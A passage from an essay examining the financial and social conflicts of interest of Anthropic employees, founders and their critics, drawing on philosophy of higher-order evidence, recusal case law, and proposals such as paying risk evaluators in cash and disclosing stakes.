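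The transfer removed the couple's personal gain. But if the non-profit still holds the shares, it will have more to give away when Anthropic does well, and anyone who cares about its causes has a reason to welcome that.

At the offer price, the Anthropic founders' pledge was worth 14 times all the money Coefficient Giving has ever directed. A 2% fall in Anthropic's shares would reduce the pledge by about $2.2 billion, more than three years of Coefficient Giving's average spending. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the value of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving.

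Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. Pollard describes hopes for gifts to fight extreme poverty and study wild animal welfare, and the US Treasury secretary said at least one founder would donate to a savings programme for American children. But AI safety is a small field, and even 1% of the founders' pledge would be more than $1 billion.

The unusual design of Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund ties charities more closely to the company's growth. Anthropic says in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that its board may add another 2% of the company's shares to the original 5% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. If the company is worth $100 at the baseline, the fund holds $5. If the value rises to $150 and the board adds the full 2%, the fund holds 7% of $150, or $10.50, which is more than double the original amount available for good causes.

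Critics argue that anyone who hopes for these donations shares the employees' interest in Anthropic's success. They are right, but hopeful recipients probably have more to lose from offending the donors than from a fall in the share price. For example, a safety charity with a one in five chance of receiving $10 million from Anthropic's staff could expect $2 million on average, so a 2% fall in the shares would cost it $40,000. If signing the statement had a one in 1,000 chance of causing that fall, the expected cost of signing would be $40. But if signing offended the donors and halved the charity's chance of a grant, the expected cost would be $1 million.

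These figures are invented, but they show why a charity might worry much more about donors' goodwill than about the share price. Charities are also less secure than employees, who keep their vested shares even if they criticise Anthropic. A charity has no right to money that nobody has given it yet. Most of the employees' shares were still locked up in November, so a group that signed then risked offending donors who had not yet chosen where their money would go.

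Cameron Meyer Shorb of the Wild Animal Initiative told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. They learned this partly from Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor to the movement who went to prison for fraud. But spreading the risk among Anthropic employees is difficult, because even 100 of them have the same source of wealth and, in many cases, the same friends.

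Some donors may admire a charity for criticising their employer. Anthropic's staff include people who say publicly that the company has no adequate plan for superintelligence, and they might well fund its critics. A large donor could test Hendrycks's claim by promising in advance not to penalise anyone who signs the statement. If groups then signed, fear of losing money had probably kept them from signing earlier.

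Public criticism of Anthropic is a skewed sample of what safety groups think. The groups that can speak most freely are protest groups that never expected a grant from Anthropic's staff and groups with their own money, such as the Future of Life Institute, which received cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars from Vitalik Buterin in 2021. Research groups that work closely with AI companies may know more, but they have more to lose by speaking.

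### What critics gain from warning of disaster

The industry's defenders have turned the argument about motives on the critics. Wang (2026), in *INVESTIGATION*, a report in the Stanford Review, alleges that effective altruists used a network of charities, research groups and political action committees to build public support for a government-imposed slowdown. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog called the Midas Project, has a counter-charge. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups are promoting such attacks for reasons of their own. He concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to warn the public about AI and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. (Johnston also signed the MisAnthropic statement.)

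Coordination and funding are poor evidence that a group's beliefs are distorted. People who sincerely expect a catastrophe would raise money, recruit allies and agree on a message, and so would people who had invented the danger. Stronger evidence would be that groups became more alarmed after winning grants from funders who wanted alarm, while similar groups that were turned down did not.

Critics also have things to gain. A campaigner against AI who became convinced that it was harmless would need a new job and would probably lose some friends. Frightening predictions attract journalists and readers, and many people know Soares for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Critics who care most about present harms have a position to protect too. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute says that Anthropic has always paid too much attention to possible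 catastrophes and too little to existing harms, and calls its reputation a "veneer of safety". If the public came to accept Anthropic's priorities, hers would get less attention.

Former insiders who gave up wealth also have a stake in believing they were right to leave. Coxon left Anthropic before his shares vested, and every rise in the share price makes it more painful for him to conclude that he could have stayed with a clear conscience. It would be strange to count the prospect of losing a fortune as a source of bias but not the sacrifice of one.

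Other critics had to overcome a personal interest to speak. According to Alexander, Bengio has said that he regretted his life's work. Believing that the work was safe would surely have been easier on his pride. He has since gained a new public role, but he could not have counted on that when he changed his mind.

### Are the two sides' stakes equal?

Outsiders have far less money at stake than insiders. A campaigner on a generous salary of $200,000 would need 220 years to earn the $44 million that an average Anthropic employee held at the offer price. Many technical critics could earn far more by joining an AI company, so greed is a poor explanation of why they haven't.

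That does not make critics 200 times less biased. The agents who valued a company for buyers and sellers were strongly biased even when they were paid a flat fee, apparently because they had a client to represent. Campaigners represent a cause every day, much like the debaters who came to believe in sides they had been randomly assigned. If arguing for a side distorts judgment more than pay does, Anthropic's head of policy and the director of PauseAI may be about equally biased, and the engineers who seldom argue for a side may be less biased than either.

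Insiders and campaigners also have a stake in different beliefs. To justify staying, an Anthropic engineer who fears a catastrophe needs to believe that their work makes one less likely. Elmore needs to believe that AI is dangerous enough to justify a pause. She could decide that the world is slightly safer with Anthropic than without it and still demand that every company stop, though this might annoy her followers. So campaigners' incentives should distort their view of the danger more than their view of Anthropic's effect on it, whereas insiders' incentives bear directly on their view of that effect.

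This difference is smaller for people whose criticism targets Anthropic itself. Someone who has told newspapers that Anthropic is the most dangerous company in the world would be embarrassed to conclude that its work reduces risk.

Insiders' stakes are also more alike. Thousands of Anthropic's employees own the same shares and work with the same colleagues, so one bias could affect them all. Critics include novelists, philosophers, rival executives and people who want to shut the industry down. Their biases might partly cancel out on some questions, such as how soon AI will become dangerous, where Verdon and Elmore have reason to disagree. They are less likely to cancel out on the question of whether Anthropic deserves its reputation.

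### When opponents agree

If no neutral judge is available, listeners could look for points where people with opposed interests agree. Suppose again that a listener starts out 50% confident that the company lowers the risk. An insider believes that it does in 95% of cases where this is true and 80% where it is false. A critic with the opposite bias believes it in only 20% of cases where it is true and 5% where it is false.

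In this example, if an insider and a critic both say that the company lowers the risk, and they have judged independently, the listener's estimate should rise to about 83%. A "yes" from one disinterested expert would raise it to 80%, and two insiders who agreed would raise it only to about 59%. Nearly all of the increase to 83% comes from the critic, whose "yes" alone would have raised the estimate to 80% because it went against the critic's bias.

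The drawback is that, with these figures, the insider and the critic would disagree 77% of the time, and the listener would learn nothing from their disagreement, whereas a neutral expert's opinion would be informative every time.

The opponents' interests also have to conflict on the question they are answering. Members of the MisAnthropic coalition share an interest in Anthropic not being seen as a safe company, even though they want opposite things from AI and Hendrycks said that they "disagree on almost everything". A rival executive benefits if customers stop thinking of Anthropic as the safe choice, and a campaigner benefits if legislators stop treating it as the voice of AI safety. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The signatures from academics are stronger evidence, provided the academics reached their view independently and not by reading the same few critics.

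The Pacing the Frontier petition has a similar weakness. By 28 July, its signatories included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. The three companies are rivals, but all might benefit from a slowdown that preserved their lead over other developers.

Better examples come from people who concede something to the other side. Hubinger admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which did not flatter his employer or his own work. On the other side, Soares (So8res) writes that he has no confident answer to whether it can be moral to build a technology that threatens everyone in the belief that one can do it more safely than competitors. He has spent years opposing the companies that do this, so his uncertainty is more informative than the same words would be from Amodei.

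These concessions support the view that the danger is serious and unsolved, but they don't settle whether Anthropic increases or reduces it. The most valuable testimony on that question would come from an OpenAI researcher who says Anthropic's example made OpenAI more careful, or an Anthropic researcher with unsold shares who says Anthropic's releases made rivals cut corners on safety.

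## Does a conflict of interest create a duty to defer?

Insiders who accept that money and status may have distorted their judgment still have to decide how to respond. Some critics ask them to adopt the verdict of people with less at stake, but several less drastic responses are possible. Showing that someone has a conflict of interest isn't enough to establish which response is right.

### Five possible responses

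An insider's possible responses, from weakest to strongest, are to discount their own view, seek criticism, submit the decision to review, recuse themselves or defer. Each response involves different things for an employee deciding whether to stay than for a leader deciding whether the company should continue.

| Response | Employee deciding whether to stay | Leader deciding whether to continue |
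|---|---|---|
| Discount | Be less sure that the work helps | Require a larger margin of benefit over risk |
| Seek criticism | Ask informed opponents for their best case against staying | Commission the best case against the company's strategy |
| Submit to review | Explain the choice to people outside the company, and answer their objections | Let people without a stake examine the decision, and give reasons for overruling them |
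| Recuse | Step aside from particular decisions, such as whether a model is safe to launch | Let people without a stake decide |
| Defer | Believe what disinterested judges believe about the work, and act on it | Believe the company should stop if such judges believe it, and stop |

Deference is easy to confuse with recusal, but an insider who defers has to change their mind. A judge who steps aside from a case because her brother is the plaintiff can still think she would have ruled fairly.

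An employee can't hand the decision whether to stay over to someone else, since resigning would also be making that decision. A chief executive has more options, because a board, a regulator or an outside panel could decide whether the company trains its next model. When Carlsmith joined Anthropic, he chose to discount his own view and seek criticism.

### Evidence about one's own reasoning

Philosophers call evidence about how reliable one's own reasoning is "higher-order evidence", as distinct from evidence about the question itself. David Christensen, in *Formulating Independence*, gives the example of a pilot over Alaska who works out from her gauges that she has enough fuel to reach Sitka. She then notices that she is above 13,000 feet, where a lack of oxygen is likely to impair her reasoning. Her gauges haven't changed, but she should now be less confident that she has enough fuel.

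In another of his examples, Alicia draws a correct conclusion about some people's birthdays and is 99% confident in it. She then learns that someone had slipped her a drug. She has taken it before, and when she felt sure of an answer under its influence, she was wrong 30% of the time. Her confidence should fall to about 70%. She gets this figure by treating herself as a measuring device and asking how often its readings are right. She can't conclude that the drug didn't impair her on the grounds that her answer follows from the facts, because that would rely on the reasoning the drug has put in doubt.

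In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen calls the rule behind this Independence. When someone disagrees with you, you should assess their opinion without relying on the reasoning that led to your own. An Anthropic engineer breaks this rule if she dismisses Zarkesh's doubts by arguing that the company lowers the risk, so Zarkesh must be mistaken. She could still point out that Zarkesh hasn't seen the company's internal work since leaving, because that would matter whichever of them was right.

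This might seem to prove too much, since every belief has causes unrelated to whether it is true. Katia Vavova's *Irrelevant Influences* (2016) discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who studied at Oxford and accepted a distinction in the philosophy of language that Harvard graduates tended to reject. He was disturbed to think that he would probably have rejected it too had he gone there. Yet the beliefs people owe to their schooling can't all be irrational.

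Vavova uses a thought experiment to separate harmless influences on belief from worrying ones. You read some data and become convinced that pet therapy helps elderly patients. The researchers then tell you that they secretly primed half the participants to misread the data, but they won't say which half. You now have good reason to doubt your conclusion. The researchers could also have been primed, but nothing suggests that they were, so they needn't worry. Her principle is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it.

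By this test, AI insiders should worry, because the experiments on agents and debaters make it probable, not just possible, that having a side to defend has affected their judgment. But a participant in Vavova's experiment knows the odds that she was primed, whereas insiders know only the likely direction of their bias. Vavova gives no general formula for how far to revise a belief, because that depends on how strong the influence was and how good the evidence for it is.

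### Checking the arguments again

A natural reply is that the engineer should re-examine her arguments, keeping her belief if they are good and dropping it if they are bad, so her shares don't matter. Several philosophers defend views like this, and *More Hope for Conciliationism* describes it as unsettled whether higher-order evidence should change our beliefs about the original question.

Alex Worsnip gives the best answer for this case in *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*. He imagines a billionaire who has sophisticated arguments that income tax is theft. The convenience of this belief is some evidence that motivated reasoning produced it, and motivated reasoning usually makes the evidence for a belief look stronger than it is. The billionaire should therefore be less confident, though he need not give up the belief. Advice to follow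 only the arguments would work for someone who never misjudged them, but the billionaire's motive can make his arguments look good again when he rechecks them.

Worsnip adds that a pattern of convenient beliefs is more suspicious than a single one. An engineer might honestly conclude that Anthropic does more good than harm. If she also concludes that the company was right to sign each computing deal and loosen each safety rule, it becomes harder to believe that her conclusions match her interests by coincidence.

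Another worry is that discounting throws away good reasoning. The philosopher Thomas Kelly imagined two people who read the same evidence, which supports a 20% chance that some claim is true. One correctly concludes 20%, and the other concludes 80%. If they respect each other and meet at 50%, the evidence seems to have counted for nothing. Christensen replies that meeting in the middle is the right response only to their disagreement, and that the person who said 80% still has a mistake to correct. Likewise, an insider who becomes less confident has allowed for a possible bias but hasn't fixed any mistake in the original argument.

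A conflict of interest also matters more to the person who has it than to some of their listeners. Christensen imagines taking a pill that has a 50% chance of ruining his algebra without his noticing. He should doubt his answers, but a bystander who can do the algebra herself has no reason to care about the pill. Amodei's shares likewise give him reason to doubt his own conclusions, and give readers reason to be careful about taking his word. But a rival's employee can see for herself whether Anthropic's example changed anything at her company, and Amodei's shares give her no reason to doubt what she has seen.

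### Deciding who is biased

Insiders might try to protect their view by pointing out that their critics are biased too. In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Nathan Ballantyne (2015) examines when people can reasonably dismiss an opponent in this way. He borrows a case in which a man at a school music contest thinks that Aksel played better than Kirsten. When we learn that the man is Aksel's father, his opinion counts for less. But if he were also a professional judge of such contests, with special training in avoiding favouritism, being Aksel's father would no longer be enough to dismiss his opinion.

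So before dismissing someone as biased, we should look for things that might counteract the bias. Ballantyne doubts that people usually do this for their opponents, though they readily believe they have overcome their own biases. An Anthropic engineer who dismisses Nate Soares because he has a book to defend should ask whether she has a similar stake in her company's strategy. Critics should likewise ask whether an insider wrote down their views before joining, or has a record of arguing for things that cost the company money.

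Good intentions can't replace such checks. Ballantyne compares the problem to a pilot who may be short of oxygen. Feeling alert doesn't show that she has enough, so she needs an instrument that the altitude doesn't affect. He also warns that arguing against oneself can backfire, because people who struggle to think of many objections may become surer that they were right. The students who listed weaknesses in their legal case did become less biased, so the exercise is worth trying. But insiders would do better to get objections from someone who holds the opposing view.

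Seeking criticism makes sense even when evidence of bias is too weak to justify abandoning a belief. In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Seyed Mohammad Yarandi calls such situations "gray cases" and argues that they give people a reason to investigate further.

### How much confidence should an insider give up?

Suppose an engineer starts out 50% confident that her work is good for the world, then thinks it over and approves of it. Suppose an unbiased judge would approve 90% of good work and 30% of bad work. Given 100 projects of each kind, this judge would approve 90 good ones and 30 bad ones, so approval raises the probability that a project is good from 50% to 75%.

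Now suppose the engineer's incentives lead her to approve 60% of bad work. She would approve 90 good projects and 60 bad ones. Her approval would then be weaker evidence, but it would still raise the probability that a project is good, to 60%.

She may not know whether her incentives have affected her judgment. If she thinks there is an even chance that they have, she should expect to approve 45% of bad work, and her approval raises the probability that the work is good to 67%.

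Her starting point can matter as much as her bias. If she thinks that most attempts to build dangerous technology are mistakes, she might start with a 30% probability that her work is good. An unbiased judge's approval would raise that to 56%, but her own would raise it only to 39%. Her approval would be some evidence in favour of her work, but she should still think it more likely bad than good.

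Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic on making its models more capable, said in an online discussion that he does this work because he thinks that, on balance, it reduces the risk of extinction or similar disaster. But he put the chance that doing it is a horrible and immensely harmful mistake at around 25%. He also thought that doing the same work at other AI companies was probably quite bad for the world.

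If we count the remaining 75% as the chance that the work is good, Thomas is as confident as the engineer would be if she trusted her own approval as much as an unbiased judge's. (That is generous, since the 75% presumably includes outcomes in which his work makes little difference or does minor harm.) If he reached 25% by weighing the arguments, without allowing for his position at Anthropic, the example suggests that he should raise it to 40%. If he had already allowed for it, adjusting again would count the same bias twice. Insiders who give such figures could help listeners by saying whether they have made this adjustment.

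The adjustment might not change what he should do. At 25%, the work is worth doing if the possible harm is less than three times the possible benefit. At 40%, the limit falls to one and a half times. So a bias of this size could change the decision of someone who thinks the harm would be twice the benefit, but not of someone who thinks they are about equal.

### Why people without a stake should take part

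An engineer who risked only her own life could reasonably give her judgment less weight and still do as she liked. But AI companies put other people at risk, and most of those people never agreed to it, so a small bias in the engineer's judgment endangers strangers who had no chance to correct it.

In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders argues that people without a conflict of interest must at least be involved in decisions that risk disaster. Saunders worked for three years on teams at OpenAI that studied how to keep very capable AI under control. He distrusts the influence of wealth and power, but he also thinks that people who have spent a lot of time and energy building something and making it safe can't be relied on to think critically about how it might go wrong. By that standard, many safety researchers shouldn't judge alone, even if they own no shares.

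His concern arose from a discussion while OpenAI was drafting rules for handling dangerous models. The most serious category, "Critical", covered systems that could cause a catastrophe. Saunders was disturbed that the first draft did not say whether the company would release such a model. A senior executive asked him, in effect, whether he couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several others argued against leaving this open, and OpenAI committed not to release models in the two highest categories without first reducing their risk. But the chief executive still had the main say over whether a model was safe enough, and could overrule the company's safety advisers.

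Saunders also holds that nobody should impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit, and that independent reviewers must have checked that evidence for bias. He suggests that benefits 1.1 times as large as the costs would not be enough, but ten times might be. This is a demanding standard. If the possible harm and benefit are equally large, a 25% chance of a horrible mistake makes the expected benefit three times the expected harm, and a 40% chance makes it one and a half times. Thomas would have to put the chance of a mistake at about 9% to reach a ratio of ten.

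That comparison is a little unfair to Thomas, because one engineer's job imposes far less risk than a decision to release a dangerous model. The standard applies more fairly to Amodei and the other founders, who decide whether the company goes ahead. They also have more to submit to review than METR has examined so far, including whether Anthropic makes the world safer by competing at all. Saunders ranks types of evidence that a system is safe, and he puts arguments that no independent party has examined second from the bottom, just above "vibes". Anthropic's argument for its own existence deserves at least as much scrutiny as an argument that a system is safe.

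### The rule against judging one's own case

Courts have long dealt with people who have a stake in a decision and sincerely believe they can make it fairly. The leading American case is *Tumey v. Ohio*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1927. The mayor of an Ohio village tried people accused of breaking the alcohol laws, and was paid $12 only if he convicted. The village also kept part of the fines, and he had said he would continue the "Liquor Court" if the village needed the money. The justices overturned Tumey's conviction, holding that nobody should have to face a judge with a direct, personal and substantial financial interest in convicting them.

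The justices asked whether the arrangement would tempt an average person in the mayor's position, so it didn't matter whether this mayor had given in. In 1972, in *Ward v. Monroeville*, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same test to a mayor whose town kept all the fines. He gained nothing personally, but he was responsible for the town's finances. By that reasoning, Anthropic's founders would still have a conflict of interest if they gave away every share but remained responsible for the company's success.

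The closest parallel to AI companies may be *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co.*, a 2009 U.S. Supreme Court case. A West Virginia jury had ordered the coal company Massey to pay $50 million. With an appeal expected, Massey's chairman spent $3 million to help elect Brent Benjamin to the court that would hear it. Benjamin won, refused three times to step aside, and twice voted with a 3–2 majority to overturn the verdict. He said he had found no evidence that he was biased.

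The U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that the judge should have recused himself because the risk of bias was too high. It did not question his belief that he was impartial or decide whether he was right. The majority compared the chairman's spending to choosing the judge in his own case without the other side's consent. An AI company does something similar when it picks its own reviewers and decides what they may examine, because the public bears the risk but has no say in the choice.

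Larry Starcher, another judge on the West Virginia court, had publicly criticised the chairman's role in the election. He stepped aside too, and urged Benjamin to do the same. Likewise, campaigners who have called Anthropic the most dangerous company in the world shouldn't sit on a panel that judges the company, though they could give evidence to it.

The comparison with courts has limits, because companies make decisions in their own interest every day. Nobody expects a baker to recuse herself from setting the price of bread. Customers can go elsewhere, and people whom a company harms can usually sue. Neither remedy would help after a catastrophe, so the argument for recusal is strongest for the decisions by AI companies that could cause one.

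A court can also replace one judge with another. In *Tumey*, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that earlier courts had treated it as relevant when every available judge had the same interest, but other judges could have heard Tumey's case. A neutral panel on AI may be impossible, because nearly everyone who knows AI companies well has some stake in them. But their stakes differ, and a panel with mixed interests would still be better placed to decide than a founder alone.

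The dissenters in *Caperton* raised a more practical problem. Chief Justice Roberts objected that "probability of bias" was too vague a test for judges to know when to step aside, and Justice Scalia feared that lawyers would use it as a tactic. An AI company could face similar tactics if rivals tried to disqualify every expert who had ever praised it.

None of these rulings required a judge to change his mind. Benjamin could go on believing he had been right about the $50 million. The legal rule and Saunders's principles therefore support a duty to let others review, and sometimes make, decisions that put the public at risk, but not a general duty to believe what outsiders believe. An insider would have a duty to adopt someone else's belief only if she had good reason to think that person was more reliable on the question at issue. An engineer may well have such a reason on parts of the question.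 For example, if an employee of a rival company describes whether Anthropic's releases made that company hurry, she should probably accept the account unless she has better evidence.

### Objections to deferring

Outsiders disagree with one another. For example, the signatories of the MisAnthropic statement are split on whether AI development should pause. An insider who deferred to outsiders would therefore have no single view to adopt.

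This is a good objection to deference, but it doesn't restore the confidence insiders lost through their conflict of interest. If the best-informed outsiders are evenly divided on whether Anthropic lowers the risk, its staff have reason to move closer to even odds rather than rely on their own verdict. Review and recusal also don't depend on agreement. The justices in *Caperton* split five to four and still settled the case, and a panel can likewise decide by vote whether a company should train its next model.

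A harder problem is choosing whom to trust. Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence a novice could use to choose between two experts who disagree: their arguments, the views of other experts, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. All five are hard to use here. An engineer may know a great deal about AI models but be a novice about how companies react to one another, so she may mistake a fluent argument for a good one. The number of experts on each side means little if they copied their views from the same few people. No credential certifies anyone as an expert on whether Anthropic should exist, and most people who might count as experts have interests of their own. Track records would be the best guide, but nobody has a record of correctly judging what would happen if a particular AI company didn't exist.

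The engineer therefore has a lot of discretion in choosing whom to defer to, and her bias can affect her choice. If she already knows which five of ten respected outsiders approve of her work, she can find a reason to trust one of those five, and she may sincerely believe that she chose the wisest of the ten.

But she can't avoid the problem by trusting herself, because then she is choosing an expert with a known conflict of interest. She can reduce it by choosing her advisers before she knows their verdicts, or by letting somebody else pick them. A company and its critics could take turns striking names from a long list of qualified people, as parties to a dispute sometimes do when choosing an arbitrator, so that neither side selects its own judge.

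Some philosophers object to deferring on moral questions in particular. A person can rely on a chemist about which substances are poisonous, but it seems odd to rely on someone else about whether poisoning people is wrong. Alison Hills argued in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that we should try to understand why an action is right, and that being told the answer doesn't give us this understanding. Deferring to an expert also risks making an insider feel that the responsibility has passed to the expert.

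But much of the judgment about whether to participate is factual rather than moral. It depends, for example, on whether rivals would slow down if Anthropic did, and relying on better-informed people about facts doesn't evade responsibility. Moral deference can also be the responsible choice when mistakes would hurt others. In *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), David Enoch imagines a man who tends to support his country's wars when they begin and decide later that they were unjustified. He has a friend who usually recognizes from the start that they are unjustified. Enoch argues that the man should rely on his friend's judgment about the next war, because insisting on his own would expose other people to a greater risk of injustice.

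Looking back, the man has judged that his friend was right. AI insiders seldom have such evidence about anybody, so Enoch's argument gives them less reason to defer than it gives him. But outsiders have a claim to a say in how much risk the public should accept, and it doesn't depend on their being wiser. A surgeon asks for a patient's consent because it is the patient's body, and she needn't think the patient knows more about surgery or ethics. Members of the public can likewise claim a say in decisions that might kill them. A leader who grants that claim accepts their authority over the decision, but can still think they are making a mistake.

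An insider who hands over a decision is still responsible for whom they trust and for what they do with the answer. Saunders urges AI company staff to act from their "own moral compass" and warns them against becoming passive participants. This is compatible with his call for disinterested people to take part, because he thinks people should use their own values to choose principles that would limit the damage if they turned out to be wrong. Asking for outside review can be one of those principles.

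The last objection is that the most conscientious employees would be the ones to take such a duty seriously. If they defer to critics and resign, the less conscientious ones remain. Saunders reports that many, and perhaps all, of the people who spoke up against releasing Critical models later left OpenAI. Suppose three objections are enough to stop a launch and four people on a safety team would object. If two of them resign out of scruple and their replacements keep quiet, the launch goes ahead, even though each resignation might have been sensible by itself.

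This is a serious objection to a rule that everyone with a conflict of interest should leave. But deferring doesn't always mean leaving. Even a fierce critic of Anthropic might advise a safety researcher to stay but an engineer who makes the models more capable to leave. Employees can also give their own views less weight, seek criticism and ask for review while still taking part in decisions.

"Someone worse would replace me" is also convenient for an employee to believe, so it needs checking. It is often easier to check than whether the company should exist. Former colleagues can say who filled earlier vacancies, whether the replacements raised objections, and whether objections made any difference. The last point matters because an employee whom managers ignore does little good by staying.

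Saunders lists signs that this point has come, such as having information withheld, being isolated from power, and seeing bad decisions go uncorrected. He thinks the safest default is then to leave, as he did after feeling that the company's leaders had ignored his proposals. An employee who has listed reasons to quit in advance could guard against explaining these signs away by asking a friend outside the industry to say when one of those reasons has arisen.

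The objection has less force for leaders, because they can recuse themselves without resigning. A founder who worries that a successor would be less careful can keep running the company but let a panel decide whether to train the next model.

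## Can the conflict be removed or reduced?

Insiders would have less reason to doubt their judgment if their companies reduced what they stand to gain. Most proposals concern money, which is easier to change than friendships or prestige.

### Paying risk evaluators in cash

In *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* (2024), Adam Scholl proposed that AI companies pay cash to the people who decide whether a new model is safe to build and release. He pointed out that the companies pay nearly all their staff, including these evaluators, substantially in equity, which would probably lose value if the company stopped releasing models. Almost everyone responsible for warning of danger could therefore lose a fortune by doing so.

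The proposal targets the right employees. A researcher whose test results can stop a launch has far more reason to worry about the share price than a colleague with no say over launches. The proposal would also be cheap. OpenAI gave employees an average of $1.5 million each in shares in 2025, and paying 100 evaluators that amount in cash instead would cost $150 million a year. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before it listed, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Yet no frontier company appears to have announced such a policy.

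In November 2025 Scholl asked Joe Carlsmith why he felt comfortable taking equity in Anthropic when his work on Claude's character might lead him to conclude that a model was unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He said equity could bias his beliefs, or could give him a reason to favour shareholders over the world even if his beliefs stayed the same. Refusing the equity would do much to solve both problems, and outsiders could see that he had refused it.

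But he thought the sum was too large to turn down casually. He could donate some of it, and he also wanted security, money for his family and the freedom to fund his own projects. He planned to accept the equity for now, keep discussing the question with friends and colleagues, and give the shares up later if his role or understanding changed.

This answer is unusually frank, but it leaves the decision to a future Carlsmith who will have more to lose. He could guard against that by naming the change in advance, for example by promising to give up his shares before accepting any job that gives him a say over whether a model launches.

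Carlsmith also asked which rule would be best for everyone, and was unsure. Companies could pay nobody in equity, or replace equity with cash for safety staff alone while keeping their total pay the same. They could pay safety staff less, or the safety community could press safety staff to take a voluntary pay cut. He worried that lower pay would push strong researchers who care about both safety and money into work on making models more capable.

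That is a good objection to lower pay, but Scholl proposed changing only the form of pay. Even so, equal pay may not stay equal. OpenAI's valuation roughly tripled during 2023, so an evaluator who took $1 million in cash that January would have seen a colleague's $1 million in shares grow to about $3 million. A company could narrow the gap by paying evaluators in a fund that tracks the whole stock market, though this would still look like a bad deal during an AI boom.

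Evaluators paid in cash also depend on their employer. Carlsmith noted that someone might keep quiet to protect a salary, and the agents in Moore and colleagues' experiment were still biased when paid a flat fee. A contract could promise two years' pay to any evaluator the company dismisses after they object to a launch. The evaluator would still lose their colleagues and access to unreleased models.

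Another objection is that a warning is more credible when it costs the speaker money. A participant in the discussion with Carlsmith thought such a warning might persuade colleagues inside a company, where an employee can say that a delay will lower the value of everyone's shares, including the employee's own. The participant doubted that it would persuade the public, because many people believe that talk of extinction is good for business.

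Even where listeners understand the cost, equity may be a bad way to gain credibility. In the earlier example of two experts, a warning from the expert with a stake was no more credible than one from the disinterested expert. When the company was raising the risk, the expert with a stake also warned only a quarter as often.

### Selling shares, blind trusts and pledges

Employees who already own shares can sell them and buy something unrelated to AI. This removes their financial interest in those shares, but not in equity that has yet to vest. Anthropic's staff can't sell most of their holdings until the lock-up ends, and early employees may owe a lot of tax when they sell. US government officials who have to sell assets to avoid a conflict can postpone the tax on their gains by reinvesting in approved funds, but employees of private companies can't.

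Insider trading law may also prevent a researcher from selling her shares before she makes a decision they could bias. If she has just seen alarming test results, she may know something important that investors don't, and trading on it could be a crime. US rules let her avoid this problem by adopting a written plan in advance to sell, for example, a fixed number of shares every month, whatever she learns later.

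Selling shares doesn't always reduce a person's stake, because they may use the cash to acquire more. In the discussion under Carlsmith's post, an Anthropic employee who helps colleagues plan their donations wrote that many had probably used the proceeds of earlier sales to exercise more options. Although the sales gave them a chance to diversify, those who did this ended up more exposed to Anthropic than before. The choice made sense for tax reasons and could greatly increase what they would eventually give away if the shares kept rising.

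Politicians often use blind trusts, in which an independent trustee manages a person's investments without telling them what it buys or sells. A senator with shares in 50 companies soon loses track of which ones she would help by voting for a bill, but a founder who puts $19.9 billion of Anthropic shares into a trust still knows what it holds. Under US ethics rules, an official counts as knowing about the original assets until the trustee has sold them. A blind trust therefore works for an AI founder only if the trustee sells the shares, and nearly all the benefit comes from the sale.

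Control of a company can be separated from financial interest in it, so founders need not lose control by selling their shares. Dario Amodei already votes shares that he has given to donor-advised funds.

A binding pledge to charity removes the hope of personal wealth, but the donor can still hope to do good with the money. The Anthropic founders' pledges are revocable, though at least one employee has made a legally binding one. Anthropic encourages such gifts. According to the employee who helps with donation planning, the company matches donations from relatively early staff three to one on up to half their equity, and donations from later staff one to one on up to a quarter.

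The timing of the sale matters more than whether the donor can take the shares back. Suppose an engineer irrevocably gives $10 million of shares to a fund that keeps them. A 2% fall in the price then costs the causes she cares about $200,000. If the fund sells the shares on the day it receives them, a later fall costs those causes nothing. Donors usually hold on because they expect the price to rise, so a quick sale could mean less money for causes such as malaria prevention. An engineer with no influence over launches might reasonably risk some bias in her judgment for the chance to give more, but a founder, who does have that influence, has much less excuse.

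### Does it help to disclose a conflict?

Insiders who keep their shares can at least disclose them. This takes almost no effort, and although it doesn't reduce their stake, it should let listeners allow for the bias.

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants guessed the value of the coins in several jars, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jars closely suggested a figure. Some advisers earned more if the participant's guess was accurate, and others if it was high.

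Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 if the guesser didn't know about the incentive and about $24 if the guesser did. Guessers who knew discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, and they earned less than guessers who didn't know.

Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. Advisers who expect the listener to discount a figure may inflate it in advance. They may also feel less obliged to be impartial once they have warned the listener. The second reason is more worrying for AI companies, because an engineer who discloses her shares at the start of an essay may feel that she has dealt with the problem and no longer needs to check her reasoning for bias.

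Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted advice less when the adviser admitted a conflict of interest, but felt more pressure to follow it because refusing it now meant denying the adviser a benefit. The pressure eased when someone else disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private. Readers of an essay by Amodei can already decide in private, so this pressure probably affects colleagues in a meeting more than it affects the public.

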